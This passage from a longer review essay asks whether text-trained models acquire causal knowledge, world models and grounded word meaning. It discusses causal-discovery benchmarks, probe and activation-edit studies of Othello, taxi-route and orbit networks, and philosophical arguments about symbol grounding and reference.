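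| Method | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

PC leaves an edge undirected when observation cannot determine its direction, which counts against it in the first column. Interventions determine the direction of many of those edges, as they did for the lamps. The language models could also intervene, but doing so did not help them. Random graphs scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing on this measure.

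These numbers need some caution. Deb and colleagues describe their results as an audit of the benchmark, partly because random guessing scores so high. There were only 48 problems, so the small fall in Claude's score may be noise. The models also could not run code, whereas in ordinary use a model might write a program that runs PC.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether other people's interventions are a good substitute for one's own. Its problems take place in an imaginary laboratory. A model reads past measurements of crystals, adjusts the properties of a test crystal, and then must predict the frequency of another crystal. It must also state the causal graph that connects the properties.

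On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from past measurements alone, but its graphs scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it had a mixture of measurements and its own interventions, its predictions were right 80% of the time and its graphs scored 0.80. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model knows the causes. Predicting the frequency of a crystal that nobody adjusts is like predicting lamp B from lamp A, which the neighbour can do quite well without knowing the wiring.

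Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a series of informative interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On problems with four variables, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but its causal graphs got worse. They conclude that supplied interventions act mostly like additional observations and do not replace the model's own choices.

That is the best recent evidence for the claim about causes. The model received a record of somebody else's interventions, which is what text is supposed to provide, and used it to predict without recovering the causes. However, the result covers only one small model and doesn't establish what a learner could get from such a record. People who write about experiments also tend to explain why they ran a test and what the result ruled out, and a bare series of interventions lacks these explanations. Such explanations made a large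 difference to Chinchilla.

Many of the failures in *CausaLab* seem to result from careless scientific practice. Models typically left about half their interventions unused, and in unsuccessful runs their final theory often contradicted data they had already collected. When Yang and colleagues added a single step in which GPT-5-mini checked its theory against its data, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), which covers 13 models and 3,802 episodes, similarly attributes 94.5% of the models' mistakes to the design of their experiments and the rest to inference. Giving the models more resources did not reliably fix this.

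Passive training might explain these poor experiments, but it does not make them inevitable, since Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned to experiment well by imitation alone. The 2026 models are also not purely passive learners, because developers fine-tune such models after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning. None of these studies isolated the effect of acting, which would require training one model on interventions it chose and an otherwise identical model on a recording of them, similar to Held and Hein's experiment with kittens.

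### What survives of the claim about causes

A learner can know what causes what without having intervened itself, so the claim is wrong if it means that intervening is necessary. Someone who reads a true report of an intervention gets the same information as the person who carried it out, and a network trained only on such reports can learn to investigate causal graphs unlike any it has read about.

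Intervention is still needed when the records are incomplete or out of date. If nobody has ever turned on lamp A by hand, the neighbour's notes may not show how the lamps are wired, and more training on those notes won't help. If an electrician later rewires the building, someone who relies on the visitor's note will still expect B to follow A, and can correct the mistake only by trying the switch or hearing from someone who has. This limit applies to a physicist without a laboratory as much as to a language model. It is a reason to let a system run tests, or to keep supplying it with the results of other people's tests, but it doesn't show that what the system learned from text wasn't causal knowledge.

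## World models found inside text-trained systems

As the crystal problems illustrated, good predictions alone do not show what a system has learned. Pezzulo and colleagues asked in 2025 whether systems such as language models form explicit models of the outside world, "like integrated spatial maps", or merely appear to. Other researchers have looked for such models in the internal activity of networks that learned only to predict sequences. They mostly study small networks trained on games, routes or orbits, because in these settings they know the true state of the "world" at every step and can compare the network's activity with it.

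### Probes and causal edits

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some variable from these numbers. To read one square of a game board, for example, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of the activations, one each for "black", "white" and "empty", and picks the largest. Researchers train the probe on some games and test it on others. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the square.

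A network may not use the information that a probe recovers from it. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so researchers also train probes on untrained networks for comparison. A probe may also recover a variable that the network does not use because that variable is correlated with one it does use.

Causal edits test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different value, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes as it should if the new value were true. A large enough change could disrupt the output whatever it represented, so careful researchers also try edits of the same size in random directions as a control.

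### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't include each disc's current colour, but a player needs the colours to work out which moves are legal.

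Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it neither the rules nor any information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. Memorization cannot explain this, because when they removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, by excluding one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

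Probes could decode the board from the network's activations. The best ones, which had a hidden layer, misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change one disc in each of 1,000 positions, and compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. Since the training games contained no such boards, the network must have derived its moves from something that functions as a board.

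Linear probes initially failed, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong variable. The network represents squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and linear probes for the player–opponent distinction were up to 99.6% accurate. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher guessed wrongly about how the network represents its world.

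The network seems to use both its internal board and some shortcuts to predict moves. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has simpler methods for late positions, when most of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board still changed the network's predictions in late positions.

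In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too recovered the layout of the board. Because these models learned the game from lists of moves, the result shows what such models can extract from a sequence but doesn't show what they had already learned from ordinary text.

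### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network that almost always predicts a legal move may still have no model of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and any column with room is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes legal predictions in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end of a game. Yet the program keeps no record of the game.

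Legal next moves are a weak test because very different boards can allow the same next move, and their differences may show only many moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, using two measures. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Distinction tests whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another.

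They applied these measures to networks trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

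| Training routes | Accuracy of position probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three networks predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced one in ten of its turns with the legal turn it rated least probable, it almost never produced a valid route. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes under this test, but failed on about half of journeys when they replaced three in four turns.

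Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers where Manhattan has none. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because a map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

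### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time.

Their causal edit "teleported" the taxi between two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at one, they subtracted the network's activation pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when they used patterns for random intersections.

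They also tested whether the network represented the streets that connect the intersections. They inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The network therefore has a fairly accurate map, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute its mistakes mainly to losing track of its position. It stores the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the current position weakens, an overlapping pattern can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. This tends to happen late in long journeys, when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the situations in the test that produced the strange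 map.

Beckmann and colleagues also challenge the compression measure. They examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The network located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, as the continuations led the network into unfamiliar situations. A low compression score can therefore result from unreliable navigation even when the network has located the taxi correctly after both routes.

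When they strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, the network's compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and its success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%. Both are still well short of perfect, so a weak position signal is only part of the problem. Their reply also does not refute the critique of the networks trained on shortest routes. In one of those, only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, and probes recovered 23.5% of streets. That network did represent the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns. A network can evidently produce good routes from the destination's direction and some information about which turns are legal, without much of a map.

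Changing how a network trains can also improve its map, even when the data stay just as passive. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. On the same random walks, this training produced a reconstructed map closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues recovered 94.8% of streets from a small network trained this way, compared with 81.9% from one of the same size that predicted only tokens.

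### Planets and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets because he had found that their orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that falls with the square of distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance from prediction to explanation.

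Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of known forces and tested whether it could predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a network whose predictions rested on Newton's laws should do well, since the force follows from the masses and the distance. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, and got a different formula each time, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law in all five.

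This comparison is slightly unfair, because a light planet's orbit around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so no system could learn that mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal their masses, and again failed to find Newton's law.

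Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tend to group boards by which moves are legal next. A network fine-tuned to report the whole board often got it wrong, yet the legal moves on the incorrect board matched those on the true one. One would expect this from training that penalises only wrong predictions of the next move. The training still helped networks learn to judge which player had more discs. After fine-tuning on that task, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

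In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins started out no more related than any others, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from accumulating.

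They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes read the force with an R² of 0.999. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

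r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with two positions has to calculate something equivalent to a, while a network with 100 can fit a curve and extend it. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the activations, so they showed that the network encodes the force but not directly that it uses it.

The curve-fitting network predicted more accurately over long periods, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy would therefore favour the curve-fitting (Keplerian) network over the force-based (Newtonian) one. But if a collision changed the planet's orbit, a force-based network could predict the new orbit after seeing two positions, whereas a network that fitted an ellipse to 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to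 generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

### General-purpose language models

These tests are much harder to run on models such as GPT or Claude, because nobody can list the possible states of everything their training text describes. Researchers therefore test these models on small, artificial worlds.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the seating completely. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible. It scored only 0.21 on this measure, called compression, and the best score among eight models was 0.53. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the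 remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so even a model with an excellent command of Newtonian mechanics could have failed to recognise that the question called for it. Developers have also released much stronger models since.

There is also evidence that language models form world models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that a map of the world emerges when researchers project a language model's representations onto a suitable plane. Beckmann and colleagues cite more recent work that found representations of spatial layout in language models. They also cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from the text in their prompt but still fail to use it when a task requires it. Similarly,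 the taxi network represented the map well but sometimes failed to track its position on it.

I put more weight on the experiments with small networks, because only they compare the internal activity with a complete record of the truth. They show that prediction alone can produce a world model. We still don't know how much of a large model's behaviour depends on such world models.

### State and change under action

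The experiments give different answers for the two senses of "world model".

| System | Represents the present state | Models how actions change it |
|---|---|---|
| Othello network | Yes, confirmed by edits | Partly: it represents which discs the last move flipped |
| Taxi network, random walks | Yes, confirmed by edits | Yes, for most streets |
| Taxi network, shortest routes | Weakly | Weakly |
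| Orbit network with two positions | The positions are its input | Encodes the force, but the data contain no actions |
| GPT-4 on seating puzzles | Inconsistently | Not tested |

Most of the Othello edits changed the network's representation of the current board. They show that the network uses this representation to find legal moves, but not that it predicts the board that will follow a move. Nanda and colleagues came closer to showing this when they edited the representation of a newly flipped disc, after which the network's predictions largely matched a board on which the disc had not flipped. But the flip came from a move already made, so the result doesn't show that the network can compare the results of moves it might make.

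Beckmann and colleagues' street test bears more directly on active inference. They supplied a state and an action and checked the next state, which is what a transition model should predict. The network learned this from records of journeys it had not chosen. But as they describe it, the network navigates by favouring legal turns that point towards the destination. An active inference agent would use its transition model to compare whole sequences of actions, and they do not report that the network does anything like this.

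The orbit networks are passive predictive models, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes from models conditioned on an agent's actions. Their outputs do not affect the planets' motion, so the networks' failure to find Newton's law is weak evidence about whether passive learners can model the effects of actions.

### Would an active learner be more coherent?

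None of the taxi or orbit experiments compared the models with an active learner, so they cannot show that passive training caused the failures. Some of the replies give evidence against that explanation. Liu and colleagues changed the network's inputs and design, and it learned a representation of force while still training on recorded orbits.

Training on random walks produced a far better map than training on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their measures and one trained on championship games did poorly. The random data sets were also much larger, so their variety may not fully explain the difference, though it plausibly helped. Someone who always takes the best route never learns where the other streets lead, so a record of their journeys cannot show it either. Most human text is closer to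 the championship games than to the random ones, because people write about what they have reason to do.

There is also little reason to expect animals to pass these tests perfectly. A person may know the way from home to work and from home to a friend's house, but be unable to point from work towards the friend's house. People may also conclude that San Diego is west of Reno because California is west of Nevada, when it is east of Reno. Hein's kittens, which had learned by walking, could use what they had learned when seeing through one eye but not the other. These learners could all act on their surroundings, but they still applied their knowledge inconsistently.

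Active inference gives a reason to expect such failures. Pezzulo and colleagues write that the brain's main task is to build a model that supports adaptive interaction, "not necessarily a high-fidelity map of the world". An animal that needs the same response in two situations gains little by telling them apart. The taxi network likewise produces similar patterns for intersections that allow the same turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that this makes the network more robust, since a taxi that has mistaken one such intersection for another can still make a legal turn. Grouping states by the actions they allow should count as a defect in a language model only if it also counts as one in an animal.

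These experiments do illustrate one advantage of action. The taxi network failed most often in situations that its own routes led to but that its training data almost never contained. A network that learned from its own journeys would keep reaching those situations and could correct its mistakes there. Someone else could collect that data for it, but would first have to find out where the network goes wrong.

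## Whether words can have meaning without bodily experience

One active inference argument holds that a word means something to a speaker only if it rests on a sensorimotor model the speaker already had. If so, a language model with an accurate internal map of a city might still not mean anything by the word "street". Philosophers and cognitive scientists were debating a version of this claim long before chatbots existed.

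### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which someone who knows no other language tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more words, and the learner would never find out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, were in this position because their symbols meant something only to the people who interpreted them.

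Harnad proposed solving the symbol grounding problem by linking symbols to representations of how objects appear to the senses, and he expected neural networks to be good at providing these. Language models are neural networks, but those trained only on text have no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the problem for language models the vector grounding problem, because the models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

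In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people, though it has never encountered most of what they write about.

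Bender and Koller expected the octopus to reveal its lack of understanding eventually, for example when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore change the story so that the islanders may never notice the octopus, and ask whether its messages would still lack meaning. Tests of behaviour can settle the matter if an ungrounded speaker must sooner or later say something foolish, but not if it could answer every question and still mean nothing, because the dispute is then about what meaning is.

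### Which comes first, the words or the model

Active inference researchers base their argument on the order of learning. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a person asked to pass a fragile cup. According to them, the person already knows much that the request leaves out: where the cup is and whether they can reach it, how to grip it without breaking it, what the other person wants, and how that person might feel if it broke. People connect the word "fragile" to this existing knowledge, whereas robots built on language models start with language and have the other knowledge added to it. Developers have a practical reason to start with language, since text is far more plentiful than recordings of movement.

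Pezzulo and colleagues extend the point to conversation, arguing that human language builds on older abilities such as taking turns, recognising other people's intentions and choosing actions that inform others. A child who learns "fragile" therefore also has some idea of why someone would say it.

A chapter that Friston co-wrote puts the same idea into the theory's own terms. Milette-Gagnon, Veissière and colleagues, in *An Active Inference Approach to Semiotics*, sort signs into three types, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

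- An **icon**, such as a photograph of a friend, leads the viewer to infer the same hidden state as the friend's actual presence would. It works through the likelihood, p(o|s).
- An **index**, such as smoke, points to something that regularly accompanies it, such as fire. It works through the model of how one state leads to another.
- A **symbol**, such as a word, works by convention. People have a convention when they share a generative model, and so have similar expectations about the world and about each other.

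The more complex signs contain the simpler ones, and the rules by which one symbol follows another form a higher level still. On this account, a language model has learned the top level very well without first learning the lower ones through experience.

Even humans do not get all meaning directly from bodily experience. In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) distinguish words such as "dog", which get their meaning mainly through perception, action and emotion, from words such as "democracy", which rely more on other words. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a similar proposal, called "symbol ungrounding", in which human memory for meanings is only partly grounded in sensorimotor systems and also depends on learning from language.

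It is therefore more defensible to claim that a speaker needs bodily experience to ground some words, and can then learn others through them, than to claim that every word needs its own bodily experience. Someone who already knew a few hundred Chinese words could learn more from Harnad's dictionary, but a model trained only on text has no grounded words to start from.

### Words that refer through other speakers

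Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a speaker can refer to something without any experience of it. In their example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete, and texts this to a friend. He has read only that one sentence about Peano, and it is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. But Luke can only have said something false about Peano if his word "Peano" refers to Peano. His one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so the belief can't be what connects the word to Peano.

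If ants crawling through sand happened to trace out Luke's sentence about Peano, they would not have said anything about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The same holds for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have said something false about the tree. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because of its history and because they defer to people who know about trees.

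The argument for language models has three premises:

1. A word refers through its history in a community of speakers, and does not need the speaker to have experience of the thing or true beliefs about it.
2. The text that language models learn from has such a history.
3. A language model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

Mandelkern and Linzen take the first premise from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam and consider it well established. They do not claim to have proved the third premise. One objection to it is that a speaker must intend to use words as the community does. They reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. They leave open whether a language model could have even a simple intention like this, and whether the model itself, rather than just its words, refers to anything.

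An active inference researcher could accept the whole argument and still deny that a language model understands the word "fragile", because on this view referring to something requires very little knowledge of it. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him. The researcher could also reject the third premise. If having a convention means sharing a generative model, belonging to the community takes more than using its words in the usual way. A language model might share people's expectations about sentences but not about cups.

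Mandelkern and Linzen end with a case closer to that of a language model. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages by reading his brainwaves. He gradually becomes a competent user and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber, although he has never seen or touched them.

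Izzy's case is a good counterexample to the view that reference requires sensory contact with the thing referred to. It is less effective against active inference. Izzy chooses what to write and sees what comes back, so he has a very narrow action–perception loop. He also has a living body and evidently wants something. We can't infer from his case whether his words would refer if he had only received text and never been able to send any.

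### Internal states with the job of tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states as well as its words. They begin by separating five things that researchers call "grounding", which connect the word "dog" to different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
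| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog", as the two work out what they both mean |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. Harnad's solution, sensorimotor grounding, connects the word "dog" to an image of a dog, but we still have to explain why the image is about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding can't solve the grounding problem alone.

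Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and every movement they make from birth. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. In this network, "cup" would be closely linked to the sight of cups and the movements of grasping them. Yet the network has never touched a cup, and has only received data from people who have. If a language model's words are meaningless because it lacks direct contact with the world, this network's words should be meaningless too. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree.

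The sensorigraph is a difficult case for the claim about words because the network has rich sensorimotor models, but its training was entirely passive by the definition that Pezzulo and colleagues use. If such models are all that words need to have meaning, the network's words should have meaning. If Pezzulo and colleagues denied this, they would be requiring a speaker to have learned its sensorimotor models through its own actions. They would then need to explain why an accurate record of somebody else's actions isn't enough, when the experiments on cause and effect suggest that a learner can learn a great deal from such a record.

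Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries this information. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it wasn't selected for doing so, so it can't misrepresent fire. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

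The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can meet both conditions without a body or any input other than text. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live there. Humans also rely on such indirect chains to learn about quarks and ancient cities, but language models rely on them completely, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call a substantial difference. Their main evidence for the selection condition is fine-tuning. When developers reward accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help produce those answers, and their accuracy depends on the world. They suggest more tentatively that pretraining may be enough in narrow domains, for example to let a network trained on game moves represent the board.

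On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's words to have meaning. If a model only passes commands to a separate robot controller, its words gain no meaning from the robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière find some recent vision-language-action models more interesting, because training selects these models' internal states for helping the robot to act successfully.

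Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that fine-tuning connects a model to the world only indirectly, through human raters. A frog whose visual system mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so flies play a part in selecting the frog's visual system. A language model that gives a false answer gets a low score only if the rater notices the error. The objection holds for careless raters, whose scores would select internal states that track what raters believe. But if raters check the facts, their scores do depend on the world. A pupil who learns about volcanoes from a teacher's corrections likewise has thoughts about volcanoes, rather than about the teacher.

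Active inference researchers can't easily object that such internal states are merely statistical, because their own account of what makes a state about something is also statistical. Milette-Gagnon and colleagues describe a mathematical relation in which a system's internal states specify a probability distribution over external states. They add that this leaves out meaning as people experience it. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, write that the hidden states in an organism's model need not correspond to those in the world, or even resemble them.

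They could still deny that a language model's states are of the right kind, since according to Milette-Gagnon and colleagues, the internal states of an active inference system also encode the consequences of its actions on the outside world. They could also question whether a language model meets the selection condition. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the information must have helped "the system's persistence and/or reproduction". The frog meets this condition, but in a language model, a pattern in the weights lasts through fine-tuning, and it is not obvious that this counts as the system's persistence.

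### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defends the more radical view that a being could think without ever having had sensory experiences or the ability to process sensory information. He calls such a being a pure thinker. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel had imagined a similar character, Zoe, but Chalmers says she is not quite a pure thinker, because she can still process sensory information and had sensory experiences in the past.

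For the argument to work, a pure thinker must be possible, and its thoughts must have content. Chalmers holds that this content can come from how the thoughts are connected by inference, and that it is fully truth-conditional, meaning it determines what would have to be the case for a thought to be true. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill also explain meaning in language models by the roles that concepts play, but offer this as an alternative to reference and truth conditions.

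Mathematics is the easiest case for accepting that words can have meaning without bodily experience. A being that understood the proof that there is no largest prime number would seem to be thinking about numbers, whatever it had seen. The case is harder to make for words about physical objects, such as "cup". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are indefinitely many networks of mutually consistent representations, and ask what would make one of them a representation of our world. For example, if you swapped "left" and "right" throughout a description of a room, the result might be just as consistent as the original. Inference alone doesn't seem enough to determine which description fits the actual room.

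Chalmers acknowledges that some people who think thought needs sensory grounding would deny that pure thinkers are possible. He also notes that pure thinkers could be possible even if all conscious experience were sensory, as long as a being could think without conscious experience. His conclusion is therefore compatible with language models having no experiences.

The mathematics of active inference can't show that thought requires sight or touch, so it leaves room for thinkers without sense organs. Every system with a Markov blanket has sensory states, but in this technical sense the text that enters a language model could count as one. Active inference researchers could reply that Chalmers is describing what is possible in principle, while their evidence concerns how humans come to understand words such as "fragile". Both could be right, in which case the human route to meaning would be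 one of several.

### What text teaches about touch and movement

These arguments are about what meaning requires. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues tested something more measurable by comparing people's and language models' ratings of concepts on non-sensory, sensory and motor features.

The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The Glasgow norms include ratings of how pleasant a word's meaning is and how easy it is to picture. The Lancaster norms record how strongly people experience a concept through each sense and through movements of different parts of the body. If sensorimotor knowledge depends on having a body, text-trained models should match human ratings of pleasantness more closely than ratings of smell or the use of the hands.

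The models showed this pattern. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises the result as strong agreement on the non-sensorimotor dimensions and weaker agreement on the sensory and motor ones. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that language alone may be enough for emotion, salience and mental visualisation, but leaves sensorimotor knowledge "impoverished".

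The early version also considers learning from both language and images. It suggests that GPT-4 might match people even more closely with further sensorimotor training, but warns that the relationship may not be linear. Partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. That would be a problem for the claim about words, because training on images is as passive as training on text. The effect of images is also hard to isolate by comparing commercial models, because they usually differ in size and other training data.

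A lack of bodily experience is one explanation for the weaker agreement. Another is that people rarely write down what every reader already knows from having a body. Plenty of text mentions ladders, but little of it describes which muscles you use to carry one. Both explanations predict that models will do badly on motor features. They differ on whether better text could help, and the ratings can't be used to tell which is right.

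Text contains some perceptual information. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed models a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. They then asked the models for the codes of other colour names, and GPT-3 did well. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models' representations of colour words partly match the structure of human colour perception. These models had learned from people's descriptions how colours relate to each other.

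The two-route view predicts that language models will be most human-like with abstract words, because people also learn these largely through language. *The Grounding Gap* later tested 21 models by repeating two cognitive science experiments in which participants list the properties of a concept. On abstract concepts, the models differed from people by a large and consistent margin. Earlier studies had shown that people associate abstract nouns with many bodily, social and emotional features, so abstract words may depend on experience more than the two-route view suggests.

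The same paper examined Google's Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into separate features. It found evidence of features related to sensorimotor experience, internal bodily states and social matters. A model may therefore represent such features and still not list the properties that people do. Rating a concept for a given feature is also easier in one respect than listing properties, because the question specifies the feature.

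### Reference, knowledge and felt experience

"Meaning" covers at least three things in this debate. The word "fragile" might refer to a property of cups. A speaker might have conceptual knowledge of fragility, such as which things break and how gently to hold them. The speaker might also associate the word with a felt experience, such as alarm when a cup slips.

The philosophical replies are most convincing about reference, where the claim about words looks wrong. Luke and the people who can't identify a beech show that speakers often refer to things they have never experienced. Whether a language model qualifies as a speaker is still open, but lack of experience alone doesn't disqualify it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it allows a model to be wrong, because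 if the model's words refer, calling a steel cup fragile is a false statement about the cup and not just a string that people interpret as one.

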